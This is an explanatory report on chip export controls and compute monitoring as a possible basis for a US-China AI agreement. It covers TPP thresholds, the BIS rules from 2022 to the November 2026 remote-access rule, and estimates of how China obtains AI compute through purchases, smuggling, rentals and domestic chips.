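# Chip export controls and compute monitoring as the basis of a US-China agreement on AI

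## Why chips are the proposed basis for an agreement

Advanced AI models run on specialised chips, installed by the tens of thousands in large data centres. The computing power these chips supply is called compute. Researchers have drafted several international agreements to limit the most capable AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and observes that they largely rely on controlling the hardware. Any such agreement would need to include the United States and China. Under a typical draft, each country would report the chips it holds, accept limits on their use and let the other side check.

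The United States and China have no agreement in force based on chip export controls and compute monitoring. As of early December 2026, the two governments have a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, but they have published nothing that limits or counts compute. American export controls have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

### Training, inference and the units of compute

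A company trains a model by running a program that works through huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Training a large model takes far more compute than answering any one question, but inference adds up because models answer an enormous number of questions. Most AI compute already went to inference in 2024, when Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Much the same chips can do both jobs, which is a problem for a treaty meant to restrict training and leave ordinary use alone.

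Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP measures a total, like kilometres driven, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed.

Chips differ in speed, so adding them up requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure (8-bit is a low-precision number format now common in AI). Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because a chip's real performance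 can differ from its specifications. Negotiators would have to agree on a conversion rate of this kind for a limit to mean the same thing for Nvidia's chips as for those of Huawei, the main Chinese designer.

A short calculation connects chips to training runs. The inputs come from *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Take 200,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Suppose they achieve 40% of that peak, since chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, and run them for three months, or about 7.9 million seconds:

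200,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 7,900,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That figure is one forum estimate of the compute used to train the largest models of 2026, and the developers have not confirmed it. The largest training run in Epoch AI's list of key findings is for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This figure is based on company statements that Epoch AI describes as often vague. Both figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude, but probably not much more precise than that.

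A training run can use fewer chips if it takes longer. With 20,000 H100s the same run would take two and a half years, if nothing else changed. In the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, it would take about twelve days. A cap on chips therefore limits how much a country can train in a given time, but does not rule out a large run by someone willing to wait. The compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a model trained that slowly today would be obsolete by the time it was finished. An agreement that froze the frontier would remove this drawback of slow runs.

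### Who makes the chips

Four American companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and Huawei dominate AI chip design, the first step in production. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, with Nvidia accounting for about half of the chips and over 66% of the computing capacity.

The American designers have their chips made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose fabrication plants, or fabs, form the circuits on silicon wafers. Most of those plants are in Taiwan, though TSMC is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to draw the finest features, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot quickly copy it.

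A processor is of little use for AI unless data reaches it fast enough. High-bandwidth memory supplies that data from stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC calls its version CoWoS.

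Some of these steps reveal more than others about how many AI chips the world is producing. Phones and personal computers also use leading-edge wafers, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four American designers took only about 11% of them in 2024 and 2025. The same four companies take 80 to 85% of CoWoS capacity, and in the second half of 2025 they consumed almost the whole supply of high-bandwidth memory. An inspector would therefore get a much more accurate count of AI chips from memory stacks and packaged units than from wafers. Memory has also been the main bottleneck since 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to remain one through 2027.

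Huawei is the exception to most of this. American controls restricted its access to TSMC, and it now builds its Ascend chips, about 6% of the total in 2025, through a separate manufacturing chain. Monitors stationed at TSMC would see none of these chips, so a treaty would also need access to plants in China.

Little of the chip supply chain is in the United States or China. Several of its tightest bottlenecks are in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, so a US-China agreement that relied on tracking production would need those countries' cooperation. Most of the finished chips, however, go to the United States. It has received about 72% of AI compute since 2022, compared with about 10% for China, including the chips China makes itself, according to a summary of customs-based estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

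### Why compute and not data, algorithms or people

Developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people, and a treaty could in principle restrict any of them. Sastry and colleagues rated all four on the properties that make an input governable, relying on their own judgement rather than measurements.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
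| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Large amounts of compute are detectable because they take up space and power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking, and the site needs permits, grid connections and a building that satellites can photograph. The parties to a treaty would therefore have some chance of detecting a large undeclared site without the host's consent, although Sastry and colleagues note that a state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Satellite photographs also don't show what the chips are computing.

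Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can stop others from using them. Data and algorithms are not excludable once they are public, because anyone can easily copy them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A treaty can be enforced through chips because an operator can switch them off under supervision and suppliers can refuse to sell more to a violator. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that excludability also makes compute contested, as some countries already use it against others through export controls.

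The two sides of a treaty also need a number they can both check. Compute can be measured this way because inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed and memory. Talent has no good unit of measurement (citation counts are a poor one), and civil liberties rightly limit what governments may do to control researchers.

The concentrated supply chain mainly helps with monitoring future chips. If nearly all new chips pass through a handful of plants, monitors can record each one at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten judge such tracking sufficient with today's industry, and point out that governments could halt production altogether in the worst case. However, they assessed only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which would be immense for a step like closing TSMC's production lines.

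The case for basing an agreement on chips depends on the most capable AI continuing to need a great deal of specialised hardware. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, and small specialised models may be dangerous without needing much. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the parts of a treaty to weaken at different rates as the requirement falls. Finding hidden sites would fail first, because a small data centre looks like any other building. Tracking new chips would remain fairly effective, since each chip has its own record from the factory onwards.

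### The vocabulary of arms control

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess whether the others are complying. Most of its vocabulary comes from nuclear arms control, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 illustrates it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side made a *declaration* of how many it had and where they were. Each then accepted *inspection* by officials from the other side, who visited the declared sites and in some cases stayed for years at the gate of a missile plant to check what came out. Both governments also kept using their *national technical means*, the satellites and other intelligence tools that a state can operate without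 the other's permission. These measures guarded against *breakout*, a rapid attempt to gain a decisive lead by breaking the agreement, whether from a secret stockpile or by openly restarting production. Harack and colleagues credit new methods of verifying missiles with helping to make the treaty possible.

Each term also applies to chips. A state would declare its chips and data centres, and any it left out would be undeclared compute. Inspectors would visit the declared sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists the national technical means that could help find the rest, including satellite images, tips from insiders, electricity data, customs records and financial intelligence. It calls for warning that is reliable and early, meaning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

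The analogy is weaker for rules about how chips are used. A banned missile was a violation wherever it was, but a chip in a declared data centre may be serving customers or training a forbidden model, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computing unilaterally. Verifying what chips do, rather than how many there are, therefore requires the inspected country's cooperation.

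### Denial and mutual limits

An export control is a state's own rule about what its companies, and sometimes foreign ones, may supply abroad. It needs no consent from the country it targets and places no limit on the country that imposes it. American chip controls are meant to limit China's computing power while American companies build as much as they can. An arms-control agreement, by contrast, restricts both sides, and each accepts the restriction because it can check that the other is complying.

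Export controls and treaty monitoring rely on the same physical facts about chips but encourage opposite behaviour. Export controls give a Chinese company that has bought smuggled chips a strong reason to hide them, while a treaty would require its government to report them. Export controls might still contribute to an agreement in two ways.

One reason to base an agreement on chips is that they give Washington leverage. If China wants chips it cannot make in sufficient numbers, Washington can offer to relax the controls in return for limits and inspections. The offer loses value as China's chip industry improves, and whether the controls speed that improvement is disputed. Critics cited by Sastry and colleagues argue that the controls came too early and that it would have been wiser to keep China dependent on foreign suppliers. Others answer that China was working towards independence long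 before October 2022.

Licences, customs filings and sales records could also provide a starting point for counting a country's compute, because they record who shipped which chips where. Wasil and colleagues describe checking these records against a region's declared data centres. If the region imports far more advanced chips than those data centres can account for, the declaration is incomplete. They note that a country could get around this check by making chips at home or using older ones. The check would also miss smuggled chips, because their paperwork is false or absent.

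## How US chip export controls work now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences that might help inspectors count China's chips. It decides which chips companies may send abroad, to whom and on what conditions. BIS has rewritten the rules for AI chips repeatedly since October 2022, often to close a gap in the previous version.

A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to BIS for a licence. Under a *presumption of denial*, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under *case-by-case review*, they start with no default answer. The rules also cover many chips that never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule gives BIS authority over goods that a foreign plant makes with certain American technology, software or equipment, which lets Washington block the sale of a processor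 from TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

### Total processing performance

BIS writes its main limits in total processing performance (TPP), a score for a single chip. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula in words. In symbols it is:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, hence the 2. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion of these per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is:

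2 × 989.5 × 8 ≈ 15,832

The H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, but its score stays the same because the bit length doubles. If the score left out bit length, a chip could look faster because its maker quoted its speed in a less precise number format.

Since October 2023, the main threshold for a data-centre chip has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and an H100 scores more than three times that. TPP does not measure how fast a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange data with other chips. Both speeds matter a great deal in practice, and chip designers have taken advantage of their omission.

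### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

The first rules, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips in China. They also restricted what American citizens could do for Chinese chipmakers. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had explained the aim in a speech shortly before, saying that the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies but now wanted as large a lead as possible. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* describes the rules as unusual because the United States acted alone, targeted one country and restricted essentially commercial goods.

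The 2022 threshold combined a chip's processing speed with the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and were legal to sell to China. In October 2023 BIS therefore dropped the link-speed test and adopted a limit on *performance density*, TPP divided by the chip's area. This limit also catches small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. The same package extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop shipments reaching China through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. It also added more chipmaking equipment to the controls, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions.

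These changes dealt mainly with chips that China might buy, but in December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to chips that China might make. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the equipment controls again and restricted high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed Chinese companies that design AI chips and have foreign foundries manufacture them. It required foundries and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced processors were controlled data-centre chips unless they could show otherwise.

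The most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the same week but never took effect in practice. It was meant to manage where the world's AI compute ended up, and would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it exempted 18 close allies and partners, gave many other countries a cap within which BIS would normally approve sales, and kept a presumption of denial for the most sensitive ones. It also controlled the export of the most advanced closed models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Industry and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

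### The H20, the H200 and the price of a licence

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the 2023 thresholds. Its TPP is about 2,400, roughly 15% of an H100's, but its memory is faster, which makes it a good chip for inference. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which amounted to a ban. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. They reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

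On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. That is nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which his administration had blocked in April.

The Bureau of Industry and Security then set out the terms in January 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, falls just under the TPP limit. The memory limit partly addresses the weakness in TPP that the H20 had exposed.

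To qualify, an exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that its Chinese sales of a given chip total no more than half of what it has shipped to users in the United States. For example, if Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American users, it could export up to 500,000 to China. An independent American laboratory must test, in the United States, a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than stated in the application. The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and list any customers in China and seven other countries who will use the chips remotely. Military users are ineligible.

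The regulation does not mention the 25% share, but it limits case-by-case review to exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the country before it can go to China under these terms. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. Sales also depend on the Chinese government, which has been reluctant to let its companies buy the chips.

Under the new terms, a Chinese company can seek an H200 for a data centre in China, but, oddly, the presumption of denial still applies if it wants to install the same chip in its own data centre in another country. Until November 2026, such a company could more easily rent chips abroad than install its own there.

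### The remote access rule of November 2026

Export rules govern the movement of goods, but a customer who rents a chip over the internet receives no goods. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, and many of the data centres built there served Chinese companies. In mid-November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule to stop this. An interim final rule takes effect before the public is invited to comment, and this one has been in force since 19 November. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reads that phrase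 as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

The central provision applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million *aggregate TPP*, the sum of the scores of all the chips involved. The companies in question are those based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. The embargo list has about two dozen countries, including Russia and Iran, but China is plainly the target. The threshold converts into H100s as follows:

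12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The National Law Review made the same conversion for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This limit is low enough to catch ordinary commercial rentals as well as frontier training. On their own, 758 H100s would need about 66 years to complete the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run worked out earlier for the largest models of 2026. They draw roughly a megawatt before cooling, whereas BIS told exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Even the AI Diffusion Rule let a single customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit.

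In a hypothetical case, a server maker wants to ship 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway, where a Chinese internet company will rent 500 of them. Those 500 chips come to 7.9 million TPP, and the sale needs no licence. But the operator also runs a site in Sweden, where the same tenant uses another 300. If the two sites share work over a network so that they function as one, they are *linked data centres* and BIS adds them together. The tenant would then have access to 12.7 million TPP, and the server maker would need a licence.

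The test depends on the tenant's ultimate parent, so it makes no difference if the tenant signs through a subsidiary in Singapore or puts a Norwegian company in between. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that BIS also counts a customer from outside China that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies it with models.

BIS expects the server maker to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide these checks, BIS presumes that the server maker knew of a forbidden use, unless the server maker resolves the doubt before shipping. Chip sellers must therefore investigate their customers' customers, which many have never had to do.

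Suppose instead that the Norwegian site has no Chinese tenants when the chips arrive, but signs a large Chinese tenant two years later. BIS treats this as a new transfer, even though the chips have not moved, so the operator must get its own licence. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn buyers about this rule.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Chips that run only a *commercial recommender system*, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop, need no licence if the supplier reports the arrangement. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that BIS's introduction to the rule seems to contradict this exemption, since it gives operators of such systems only the same 90 days.

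BIS reviews these applications case by case, but it still presumes denial for direct sales of anything above the H200 class. A Chinese company therefore formally has a better chance of renting Nvidia's newest chips in a third country than of buying them.

Separately, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk there that chips will be diverted to China. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight lists a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved companies. The rule also gives foundries fewer ways to treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled when its designer has ties to China, the other embargoed countries or any of the first five countries listed above.

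The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company may therefore rent chips in Virginia that its supplier would need a licence to provide in Norway. In June 2026, two members of Congress proposed a Cloud Security Act that deals with American cloud services. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would only let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

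The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. The worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips remains.

### Whether BIS may regulate a computing service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items, meaning goods, software and technology. For years BIS advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships none of these to the customer. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law, and finds it unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in the November rule.

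BIS maintains that it is still regulating chips. It has long restricted what buyers may do with exported goods, and it argues that a data centre that starts serving a Chinese company has put its chips to a forbidden use. That argument looks strongest for new sales, which involve a physical export and a licence that depends on the buyer's plans. It is weaker for an operator that lawfully imported its chips years ago and has only taken on a new tenant. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

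BIS also maintains that some of this was already illegal. Its October 2023 rule restricted exports of chips "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now reads that phrase to cover any data centre where a Chinese company rents more than half of the compute. It has invited companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deployments contestable. The National Law Review is openly scornful of them, because the 2023 text did not expressly mention rented computing and companies had built a regional industry on the assumption that it was lawful.

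The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument about future rentals. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported that the Senate had not passed it as of mid-November. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

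Operators may comply even if they have a good legal case for not doing so, because they could otherwise lose their chip supply. BIS has warned existing providers that those without a licence face restrictions on future chip supplies. ABP Live, citing CNBC, also reported that Nvidia would not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

### What the rules record

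Each of these controls produces records that could help count chips. An application to sell H200s to China lists the buyer, the chip's specifications and the intended remote users in China. The monthly reports for the five newly restricted countries are more useful. They must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the exact product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). That is close to what a treaty's chip register would need, although the reports cover only recipients with American headquarters or parents. Importing countries may also collect records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

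US export records cover only some AI chips. A sale to an ordinary customer in Germany needs no licence, so it leaves no licence file. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing system might have changed that for many countries. BIS sees the customer checks held by suppliers and data centres only if it asks for them. Chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is, generate no export records, so China could not use these files to verify an American declaration. The records also omit Huawei's Chinese-made chips, and that gap will widen as Chinese production grows.

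None of the paperwork shows what a chip is computing, because TPP measures only peak capability. The recommender exemption does depend on how chips are used, but it relies on a report from the supplier. The H200 terms allow for model training. A company that rents out the chips needs permission to pass the resulting weights to undisclosed users, but it may make the training run as large as its hardware allows.

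## How China obtains computing power despite the controls

By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, roughly a seventh of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. This estimate comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in the newsletter ChinaTalk, whose analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to count the chips by each route.

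| Route | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Indictments and press investigations |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known clusters, scaled up for unknown ones |
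| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

### Legal purchases

Most of the legal purchases were chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the American rules then in force. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic performance, so each counts as one H100-equivalent. They also bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s by the same measure. But the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference, so the total of 460,000 H100-equivalents understates the value of these purchases to a country that mainly wants to run models.

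Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. If all of them had bought their full allowance, China would have gained 750,000 H100-equivalents, more than all its earlier legal purchases combined. But Beijing discouraged the purchases. It wants companies to use Chinese chips, and reportedly worries that the H200s contain hidden vulnerabilities.

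Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related licensed chips for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. At about $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for fewer than 100,000, so either the Hong Kong stock includes chips from other quarters or chips nobody has paid for, or the count is too high. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China but did not explain why.

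### Smuggled chips

An influential early estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS multiplied the likely number of Chinese sellers by a plausible sales volume for each, which gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 and a 90% range from about 20,000 to 800,000. In a separate check, CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities listed implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

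Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how much computing power was smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The first starts with chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI collected cases from indictments and news investigations, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and reduced that figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public, with a possible range of 10% to 80%. It based this assumption on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

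Epoch AI's second approach starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplied the number of sellers by sales per seller, much as CNAS had done, and got 700,000. Its combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 also starts from the CNAS estimate, so the three estimates agree but are not independent. They also change substantially as new cases emerge. When prosecutors revealed an alleged scheme involving the American server maker Supermicro, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

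Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, account for almost 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of cases. The Justice Department indicted several Supermicro employees, alleging that they diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025. Cases that have ended in a conviction can be much smaller. For example, a plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

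Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they considered likely to be diverted to China. Investigators can use trackers to find a smuggling route, but not to count the chips in shipments that nobody suspected.

The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to prove smuggling from missing chips. *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* (Shilov) traces Megaspeed to a Singapore unit that a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state investors set up in 2023. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found equipment containing only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. They may have gone to China, though Epoch AI allows for the possibility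 that none of them did.

American authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. The Commerce Department put it and six linked companies on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, as The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. The blacklisting followed news of a past relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with the export controls, and Beijing calls the spying suspicion groundless.

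Jensen Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any, though it was still investigating. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after it could not get access for some inspections. The testimony makes it harder to deny that smuggling happens, but the reported remarks include no estimate of its scale.

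Customs records provide a check on smuggling estimates that does not depend on guesses about sellers or detection rates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If the mix of chips was the same as in the Supermicro case, very roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents would have passed through Malaysia alone. CNAS's lowest figures for 2024 are hard to reconcile with a flow of that size continuing into 2025, although some of these servers may also be counted in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases.

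### Capacity rented abroad

In December 2025, the internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, or 45 times the threshold in the new remote access rule. Chinese customers have also reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity on contracts of five to seven years.

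ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100-equivalents counts clusters that journalists or tender documents have revealed and adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty among the known projects concerns a site in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle is developing with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

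*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower and an upper bound on the amount. The lower bound, 670,000 H100-equivalents, is the sum of reported rentals. The upper bound, about 9 million, is what remains of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 after subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and capacity set aside for American AI developers. King expects the true figure to be near the lower bound, which makes sense because the upper bound assumes that Chinese companies rent everything available.

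The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used rented chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and a foreign site, but a training run can stay entirely within one data centre. One reader of ChinaTalk suggested that China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

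This is also the route Washington can most easily close, whereas chips already inside China are much harder to take back. If the Bureau of Industry and Security refused most of the licences existing operators now need, China could lose a third of its compute within months.

### Chips made in China

ChinaTalk counted 904,000 H100-equivalents of chips from Chinese designers, of which Huawei supplied about 700,000. Alibaba's chip unit came second with about 70,000, and Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu and several smaller companies supplied the rest.

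Many of these chips were designed in China but made largely from foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, which found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, in breach of the controls. Chinese firms had also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024.

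Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Their memory comes from several places.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

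The total comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Sales data support a large increase but don't yet confirm the full figure. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to data from the research firm IDC. Huawei would have to ship over 900,000 more in the second half to reach 1.5 million.

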